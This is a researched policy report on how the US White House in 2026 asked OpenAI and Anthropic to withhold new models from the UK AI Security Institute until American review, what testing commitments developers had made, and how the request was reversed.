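# Political pressure on AI developers' safety testing: how governments influence which models safety institutes receive

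## How government institutes test AI models before release

Government safety institutes are public bodies that evaluate advanced AI models, often before public release. One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models from American frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, but only if those companies agree to share them. In September 2026 the White House asked two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. By 11 October it had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Because testing depends on a company's consent, an objection from the company's own government may prevent it, and outsiders may not be able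 to tell why a test didn't take place.

### The British and American institutes

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, calls it the first publicly backed institute of its kind in the world. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team for criminal misuse and began working more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, called the change a "reset"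 in a release on 14 February (DSIT, 2025).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within that department. It is not a regulator, so it cannot license a model, fine a developer or block a release, and most of its influence comes through advice. On 30 November 2026, AISI published a letter from its two directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). WSOC-TV reported that Burnham told a committee of lawmakers the same day that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

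The American counterpart also dates from November 2023, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, set it up as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main duties much the same as before: evaluating models, drafting voluntary standards and acting as industry's contact point in government. But Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) also records a new task, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

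That task means CAISI must defend a national interest abroad as well as test models. It does not obviously set CAISI against AISI, since voluntary testing by a research body is hardly regulation, and NIST's recent news includes joint work by the two institutes.

Its name has since changed again. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects inside NASA. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) and now the title of the centre's official NIST page. The change most likely happened between those dates. CAISI, the name under which the centre signed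 its agreements with developers, remains the more convenient label.

CAISI has a small budget and was not established by statute. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That ratio implies a budget of roughly $80 million for the British institute. As of May 2026, lawmakers had drafted bills to give CAISI permanent legal standing but had passed none of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

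The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days into the job. The Washington Post reported that his ties to Anthropic worried White House officials. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Who is Arvind Raman?*, in the Financial Express, reports that Raman, who heads the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, then became acting director.

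The White House has meanwhile become more involved in CAISI. According to a report that Reuters relayed in October, Lutnick had six months earlier invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, who runs the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). According to the same report, three of the centre's senior officials were moving to the White House to work under them. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. Critics cited in the AP's article fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being close to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Developers that deal with CAISI are now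 dealing with a body close to the president's own staff, which is not true of Britain's AISI.

### From handover to published result

Testing begins with a voluntary agreement between the institute and the developer. By May 2026 CAISI had such agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024 and since renegotiated them to fit Trump's AI policy, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just joined. The developer normally also chooses what to hand over. This choice matters because a company produces many versions of a model during training, and the version testers receive may differ slightly from the one customers later get.

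In the United States, the government now has a say, alongside the developer, in which models it gets access to. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside checks the result. The government then asks participating developers for access to the models that qualify. Participation is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order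 expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

Commercial models are usually trained to refuse dangerous requests, and often have separate filters that catch what the training misses. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement of the new agreements, the agency says that developers "frequently" supply models with these protections reduced or removed. The developer decides whether to do this, and the word "frequently" suggests that it doesn't always happen. Testers want such versions because a refusal hides what a model can do. If a filter blocks every question about nerve agents, the testers learn that the filter works on their questions, but little about what a thief or a skilled attacker could extract from the underlying model. They also need the protected version to learn how easily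 the protections break.

Testing methods vary. One is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example. Scale AI, working with the American centre, CAISI, wrote 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, had PhD-level evaluators review them, and tested about 30 frontier models. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Accuracy measures knowledge and willingness to answer measures restraint, and a tester who receives only one version of a model may be able to measure only one of them well. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified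 settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

Testing takes time, which developers are reluctant to give. The clearest figure is in the executive order, which allows up to 30 days of government access before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", selected organisations such as infrastructure firms that get it early. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14. In practice the developer controls the length of the window, since it decides when the model is ready for outsiders and when to launch.

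The order of testing also matters. Suppose a developer has a model ready six weeks before its launch date and gives American testers exclusive access for the first 30 days. A British institute then has 12 days to test it. If the developer launches two weeks early, the British institute has no time before release, even though nobody has barred it from testing the model.

At the end of the window, the testers report their findings to the developer. NIST says that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Neither institute can stop a launch, so the company may repair a weakness, add a filter, postpone the launch or carry on as planned.

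Governments also have a good deal of say over whether the public learns about these tests. AISI publishes its own research, including a report on trends in frontier AI. In the United States, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The halt does not look complete, since CAISI's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, several days after the reported instruction. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so CAISI did not need the developer's consent to test it. The administration also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when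 CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

The system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, is a main public record of outside testing. It is imperfect because the company writes it and may leave out a tester for confidentiality. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased and so had no public launch document to mention the test. The lack of a published result is therefore weak evidence that no test took place, and does not establish that the developer kept the model from an institute.

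### Four explanations for a model not being shared

Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not shared the latest version of its Mythos model with AISI and had given no explanation. At least four explanations are possible in such a case, and they differ in who made the decision and what evidence it leaves. In a hypothetical example, a Californian developer has given AISI early access to its last three models but does not share the fourth.

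The first possibility is a formal order, a government instruction with legal force. For example, the Commerce Department might tell the company that it needs a licence before any foreign national may use the new model, and the company might close the British testers' accounts that afternoon. The order would be a dated document that gives a legal basis and names an official, and the company would create more records if it applied for a licence or went to court. Foreign customers and the company's own foreign staff would lose access along with AISI. The Commerce Department issued an order of this kind in June 2026, when it temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic. The letter may stay secret, but a company under a legal prohibition has good reason to say so when people ask why it stopped a test.

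Suppose a US official telephones an AI developer's head of policy and, without citing any law, says the White House would prefer the company to wait before sharing its model with the British institute. The company has a federal contract up for renewal, and it agrees. Such an informal request may leave no official record. The evidence would be notes of the call, messages, or people on either side willing to confirm it. Timing can also be evidence. If two or three competing developers stop sharing models in the same week, and resume after hearing that the White House no longer objects, a common request explains the pattern better than separate scheduling problems would.

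A developer may also withhold a model from AISI, the British institute, without any government asking it to. Its executives may have seen a rival fall out with the US administration, guess that giving a foreign government early access would annoy the same people, and drop the British test to be safe. This is anticipatory compliance, which means doing what one expects a government to want before it asks. It is the hardest of the four to prove, because officials can truthfully deny having asked for anything and the reasoning exists only in internal memos and the memories of those involved. Outsiders can only compare developers. If those with little to fear from Washington keep sharing models with AISI while more exposed ones stop, that suggests anticipatory compliance, though the companies differ in many other ways.

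Finally, a company may cancel all outside testing for its own reasons. For example, the launch may be two weeks away, the engineers who would support outside testers may be busy with bugs, and the model may use a training method that the company wants to keep from competitors. This case differs from the others in that the company cuts off every outside tester, including CAISI and private evaluators, and its internal schedule was already tight before any official took an interest.

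When a developer doesn't give a foreign institute a model before release, the most useful fact for explaining why is whether the home government's institute received the same model in the same weeks. If CAISI in the US had it and AISI in the UK did not, general secrecy towards outsiders is a poor explanation. Politics may not be the reason either, because a company with time for only one tester might choose the one in its own country for easier paperwork or the chance to test on classified systems.

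More than one of these explanations can be true. A White House request may reach a company that was already short of time and partly wanted a reason not to share its model. The question is then whether the company would have shared the model without the request. The best evidence would be internal planning documents from before the request, which outsiders rarely see. In the Mythos case, Bloomberg's account establishes that AISI went without the model, but not which of the four explanations, or what combination of them, was responsible.

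## What developers promised about outside testing

Whether AISI had any claim to the Mythos model depends on what Anthropic had promised, and to whom. Since November 2023, frontier developers have agreed to about a dozen texts that mention outside testing. In most of them, the companies promise something weaker than handing over a model, such as considering outside testers' findings or publicly naming the testers. Among the published texts, only Google DeepMind's memorandum with the British government explicitly promises AISI access to models, and it is not legally binding.

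### The Bletchley and Seoul texts

The earliest text is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement summarizing what participants agreed at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In the statement, governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models "developed within their countries". External testing of a model built in California is therefore a matter for the US government first. Britain has a role because governments said they would work, where appropriate, with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". The companies accepted responsibility for testing their own models but did not promise to give the models to any government.

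Two other passages help countries that use a model but didn't build it. The first preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory. In the second, governments planned to share test results with countries where the model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. Britain, for example, would get the results of an American test, which is less useful than having the model.

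The British government announced its new institute in the same statement and said the institute would be ready to assess the next generation of models. The statement contains no promise by the companies to supply those models.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen organisations that had agreed to them, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. The signatories affirmed their commitment to "internal and external red-teaming", which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they did not specify who the outsiders should be.

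Under the first numbered paragraph, on risk assessment, companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The examples of evaluators are "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters.

This wording gives the US government a say over AISI's standing with American companies. AISI isn't part of Anthropic's home government, for example, but the commitments could still require Anthropic to take an AISI evaluation into account in one of two ways. AISI could be one of the "other bodies", but then the US government decides whether it is appropriate, and can presumably change its mind. AISI could also count as an independent third-party evaluator, which needs nobody's approval. That reading fits the words,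 since AISI is independent of Anthropic. But the commitments list governments and government-approved bodies separately from third-party evaluators, so the drafters may have meant only private testers.

Neither reading lets the US government veto which evaluations a company considers. The list begins with "such as", so a company may also consider evaluations from bodies not on it. The home government can only withhold the approval that would put a foreign institute clearly on the list.

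Under a later paragraph, when details are too sensitive to publish, companies "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". This most naturally means a body appointed by the home government, which for an American company suggests CAISI. AISI might still be a trusted actor, because the word "including" allows for others. But a company could satisfy this paragraph by sending a summary of its own biological-weapons tests, without sharing the model so that others could run theirs.

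Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, starts from these passages in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025). The drafters left the question in his title open. The commitment to assess risk also covers training, "as appropriate", so information that a government might reasonably want could exist months before launch, but the companies did not agree to a date for sharing it.

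The signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company that involves no government could comply by saying so. The signatories also accepted that their approaches might change, and promised to give their reasons for any changes in public updates.

Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its home government, as defined, is American because the Seoul signatory is Google, a Californian company. Under the Bletchley test, which was where a company develops the model, Britain could claim a role in evaluating whatever DeepMind builds in London.

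### Agreements with the American and British institutes

The American agreements are more specific. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each one sets up a framework for the institute to receive "access to major new models" before and after release. This wording leaves open which models count as "major", and Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

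OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement in a post quoted by SC Media. He said it was important for testing to happen "at the national level" and that the US needed to keep leading. He may have meant national rather than state testing, but a company that takes this view has little reason to treat a foreign institute as its main tester.

In 2024 NIST said the American institute planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute". This plan did not give the British institute any rights.

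CAISI's May 2026 announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI no longer mentioned the British partners. The new agreements provide for "government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available", and NIST said they would also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Early access for a foreign government, even a friendly one, fits less easily with that purpose. The omission proves little by itself, since press releases leave things out. But NIST's announcements summarise the agreements without reproducing them, so the renegotiated versions could contain a clause about the order of testing, or about foreign institutes, without outsiders knowing.

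The US and UK governments have also made promises to each other in a technology memorandum, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. They aim to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, and mention exchanging staff and improving understanding of "the most advanced model capabilities". Developers are not parties to the memorandum, so if the White House keeps models from AISI, the US government is responsible for any inconsistency with it.

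Britain's memoranda with the three leading developers vary considerably. Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the earliest in February 2025. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's partnership with AISI, to understand what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. This wording is fairly firm, but it covers only research, and the memorandum contains no promise to provide models before or after release.

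The OpenAI memorandum of July 2025 is looser. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) states that the company and the government "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks". This "may include expanding the existing partnership" with AISI through a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI accurately described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore", so it could consider the programme and decide against it without breaking its word.

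Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), joint research will proceed "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum runs for 36 months. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, signed it, though the contracting party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

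Even this promise is vague on the points that matter most before a launch. The clause does not mention release dates or specify whom AISI has priority over. AISI might come ahead of other governments, or only ahead of academics and ordinary customers. The company's own account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), leaves both possibilities open. Isaac and Larter write that DeepMind has worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. They present the new agreement as a step beyond testing, in which DeepMind shares models, data and ideas to speed up research. AISI could receive a model for that purpose a month after launch.

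### The EU code and the promises of September 2026

Other promises cover outside evaluators in general, not just government institutes. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is the most detailed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess models that may pose "systemic risks", the EU's term for large-scale harms. The evaluator could be AISI or a private firm. Signatories can skip this assessment if the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they search properly and find no suitable evaluator. The code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so ignoring it carries some legal risk.

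In September 2026 the two companies at the centre of the White House request also promised to use embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Embedded evaluators could see much more than a tester who gets a finished model for two weeks. But a third party need not be a government or come from abroad, so each company could keep this promise with American evaluators alone. In November Amodei included independent evaluators among his proposed principles for AI legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

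President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, within days of reports that the White House had asked for models to be kept from AISI. The accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

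Under the accord, each company will work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording printed by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Checking those controls is different from testing what a model can do. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its planned biological-weapons tests and has working alarms for unauthorised hacking, without ever asking the model about a pathogen.

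The companies also control who does the testing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. They will meet among themselves to set standards. A company could choose AISI as its evaluator, but it has little apparent reason to, because the president who signed the accord leads the administration that reportedly objected to AISI going first.

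### Would withholding a model from AISI break a promise?

Suppose Anthropic gives a finished model to CAISI, and ONCD, the White House cyber office, asks the company to withhold it from AISI until the American tests are over. If Anthropic agrees and those tests end after the launch, AISI can't test the model before release.

This is close to the reported request, which on its face was only for a delay. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 also points towards later access. The company said it was working with the US government to extend the model to domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which relays a Politico story in Greek. But with so little time before a launch, the difference between delayed access and no access matters less for pre-release testing than for research.

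The case that the US would breach the Bletchley statement by using its position to shut out Britain, the summit's host, rests on the statement's general purpose. Governments and companies met to collaborate on testing, and they recognised that countries where a model is in use have their own duty to protect citizens. The case against a breach is stronger. The statement puts the country of development first and provides for cooperation only where "appropriate", so a US review of an American model before any other country's is close to what the participants described. The case for a breach would be stronger if the US finished its tests and then refused to share the results with Britain, although it could say that sharing was unsafe.

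Anthropic has a similar defence under the Seoul commitments. It considered the results of an outside evaluation by its home government and shared information with the body that government appointed. A critic could reply that dropping AISI, an independent third-party evaluator, for political reasons cannot be "appropriate". But the signatories did not promise to use every evaluator, and the company has a fair amount of discretion over what is appropriate.

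The critic has a stronger case on the promises about disclosure. If Anthropic has told the public that AISI tests its models before release, and that testing stops, Anthropic has arguably changed its approach, and it promised to give reasons for such changes. Announcing that a model is available only to American organisations tells the public who has access but not why. If the reason was a request from the White House, failing to disclose it is probably the clearest breach of the Seoul text in this case. Anthropic could answer that one late test is a scheduling matter and that its general approach hasn't changed, but that answer gets weaker with each model that AISI doesn't test before release.

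Withholding the model from AISI would not break Anthropic's agreement with CAISI, because CAISI received the model. If the renegotiated agreement contains a term about foreign institutes, sharing the model with AISI might break it. Withholding the model would also be consistent with the EU code, the embedded-evaluator pledge and the accord, as long as Anthropic has another independent evaluator that meets their terms.

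In its memorandum with Britain, Anthropic agreed to continue research with AISI into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. One reading is that a company that shuts AISI out of every new model has abandoned the collaboration, even if the two still hold meetings, because it is hard to study capabilities and risks properly without the most capable systems. Another is that research can continue with older models and with new ones after release, so missing one model is well within the terms. The second reading fits a single delay better, but the first would be more persuasive if American review came first for every new frontier model as a standing policy.

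OpenAI could defend itself more easily than Google DeepMind because its British memorandum lists only what collaboration "may include". If Google gave CAISI a new Gemini model and made AISI wait until after launch, it would have to argue that AISI still had "priority". Reports of the September request name only OpenAI and Anthropic, whose promises to AISI are weaker than Google DeepMind's.

Unpublished arrangements could change these answers. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a September letter that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. These arrangements could be signed documents with dates or informal practices that both sides find useful. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports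 that de Zoete also wrote that trusted relationships allow AISI to test "a range of models". That wording sounds more like an informal practice, and it does not suggest that AISI expects to receive every model.

A company that withholds a model from AISI for some weeks at Washington's request therefore breaks no clear promise in the published texts. A firm promise can help a company resist that kind of political pressure. If Anthropic had agreed to give AISI every major model 30 days before launch, its executives could tell a White House official that complying would mean breaking their word. Under the promises they actually made, they could comply and face little more than some awkward questions in London.

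AISI can do little if a developer breaks its commitments. The three British memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Britain also gave up a source of pressure when it agreed that participation would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind in competitions for government contracts. Publicity is the usual sanction for breaking the Seoul commitments, as in the 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a House of Commons committee concluded in November 2026 that AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation, and listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

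| Document | Beneficiary | Strength of duty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Governments of countries that develop models; countries of deployment may receive results | Governments recognise a role in testing; companies have no duty to share models | Diplomatic complaint |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Home governments, their appointed bodies and other trusted actors; the public | Should consider outside results and share information "as appropriate"; must explain outsiders' role and changes of approach | Public criticism |
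| US agreements, 2024 and 2026 | CAISI | Framework for access to models before and after release; the 2024 versions are not legally binding | None announced |
| UK–Anthropic memorandum, 2025 | AISI | Will continue joint research; no promise of models | None in law; political complaint |
| UK–OpenAI memorandum, 2025 | AISI | Will collaborate; may expand information sharing | None in law; political complaint |
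| UK–Google DeepMind memorandum, 2025 | AISI | "Priority technical access" to frontier models, with no date | None in law; political complaint |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Independent evaluators in general | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Possible consequences under the AI Act |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Third-party evaluators | Public pledge to embed them in the company | Public criticism |
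| White House Accord, September 2026 | An external auditor or evaluator | Commitment to outside assessment of the company's controls | None in law; reports go to the company's own board |

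## The White House request of September 2026 and its reversal

No published promise obliged Anthropic to give AISI its new Mythos model, so the dispute of September 2026 depends on what officials and executives said to each other, mostly in private. Most of the public evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers. There is fairly strong evidence that the White House cyber office, ONCD, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US authorities test new models before AISI did. It is less clear that this request is why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, and there is hardly any evidence about the models the two companies launched on 22 September.

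### Mythos 5.1 and the letter to Parliament

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved partners. The model has relaxed safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations". The company was open about this restriction but not about the reason for it. Jones also reports that customers join through two verification schemes, one for defensive cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, and that Anthropic said it developed the second with the US government.

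By 9 September the Financial Times had reported, citing unnamed British government officials, that AISI did not receive the model before its release. Minval, an Azerbaijani outlet that relayed the story in Russian, quotes one government source as saying that AISI had definitely not tested Mythos 5.1, and that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. The source added that some British officials thought Anthropic might have acted at the request of the US administration. Nobody had confirmed that suspicion at the time, and Anthropic declined to comment.

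Officials were alarmed partly because AISI had done so well with earlier versions. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the original Mythos, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Jones and ITPro both describe Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model to bypass AISI. They may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check, because the British government refuses to give a "running commentary" on the models AISI tests. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, used that phrase in a written answer in January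 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, responded to the Financial Times story without denying it. Its spokesperson told ITPro that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had "only last week" tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then formally acknowledged the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne MP, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. On 7 September Byrne had asked AISI for a meeting and a reply by 15 September, but he did not mention Mythos 5.1 (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Either de Zoete raised the model unprompted or Byrne asked about it separately after the story became public.

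In a letter quoted by ITPro, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". A named official thus confirmed that AISI went without Mythos 5.1, but he was repeating what Anthropic had already told the public. In the passages quoted by the press, he did not give Anthropic's reason, mention a request from Washington, or say whether AISI had asked for the model.

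His wording corrects the impression from early headlines that Anthropic had singled out AISI. If no foreign organisation received the model, an explanation has to cover both why Anthropic confined Mythos 5.1 to the United States and why it did not make an exception for AISI, as it had in April.

### The request becomes public

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York the same day. Burnham was there for the United Nations General Assembly and used the trip to argue that AISI should play a leading role in AI regulation and safety, according to the Bloomberg story in Business Standard.

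Two days later Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. The fullest account of that report in English is Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

The official confirmed the request and defended it, saying that the US wanted to review new models and make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The US should go first "because they're American companies", the official said, and this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The official was justifying the decision, not leaking to embarrass colleagues, and so had little reason to make up a request that would annoy an ally two days after its prime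 minister met the president.

On 25 September a British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. The confirmation matters because it comes from the other government involved, but the official may not be a third independent witness. Bloomberg did not specify whether the official had heard about the request from the companies, AISI or American counterparts, or meant only that the story matched what people in London believed.

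According to Stan, neither company would discuss the matter: Anthropic turned down Politico's request for comment and OpenAI turned down Bloomberg's. The White House replied to neither outlet. The British government said that AISI "continues to work closely with the US government, international partners and leading AI companies", which is consistent with AISI having lost all of its access or none of it. British officials privately played down the effect.

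Politico also wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Politico seems to have inferred this from the US-only release of Mythos 5.1, since the accounts of the story do not attribute it to either source. The evidence about OpenAI was even weaker. ITPro linked the request to OpenAI's new GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna models, but had no confirmation from the company when it published.

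### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Reuters' summary, published by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could now give AISI early access "without running afoul of" Trump's administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to the Telegraph, as cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the change followed lobbying by Narayan, by then the minister for AI with a seat in the cabinet.

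Narayan spoke publicly the next day at Imperial College London, and the government published his speech as Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said that ministers had worked with the US government and the developers "over the last few weeks" to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the UN General Assembly. He credited the royal gathering with bringing ministers and executives together and securing the breakthrough, according to Bloomberg's story in NDTV Profit.

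By saying "retain", the minister avoided admitting that AISI had lost anything. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. Even so, this speech is the best official evidence for the affair. The models belong to private companies, and AISI had received earlier ones by dealing with those companies directly. A minister would be unlikely to spend weeks talking to the US government about access unless that government had gained influence over it.

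Narayan's account of how Britain won the reversal deserves more caution, because he was describing his own success. Reuters presented the reversal as part of a general softening of the American position on AI safety, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. That shift might have helped AISI whatever Narayan did. Or American testers may have finished with the models, in which case the request to wait for them would have lapsed without anyone changing their mind. The Telegraph's report that the administration reversed a decision counts against this, but it is one newspaper's account. There is no public sign of what, if anything, Britain offered in return.

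Narayan also gave little detail about which models AISI had received. He said it was evaluating the latest generation, "including Gemini 4 Argon", a Google model. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. The October reports use looser phrases, such as "developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic", which could include Google, but none states that Google had withheld anything. His mention of Gemini therefore doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic had resumed sharing models, or that AISI had finally received Mythos 5.1.

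When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he did not claim that it had a right to do so. Neither government has published a record of what they agreed.

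No named American official appears to have confirmed either the request or its withdrawal. The American side of the story comes from the senior official who spoke to Politico and from the Telegraph's reporting.

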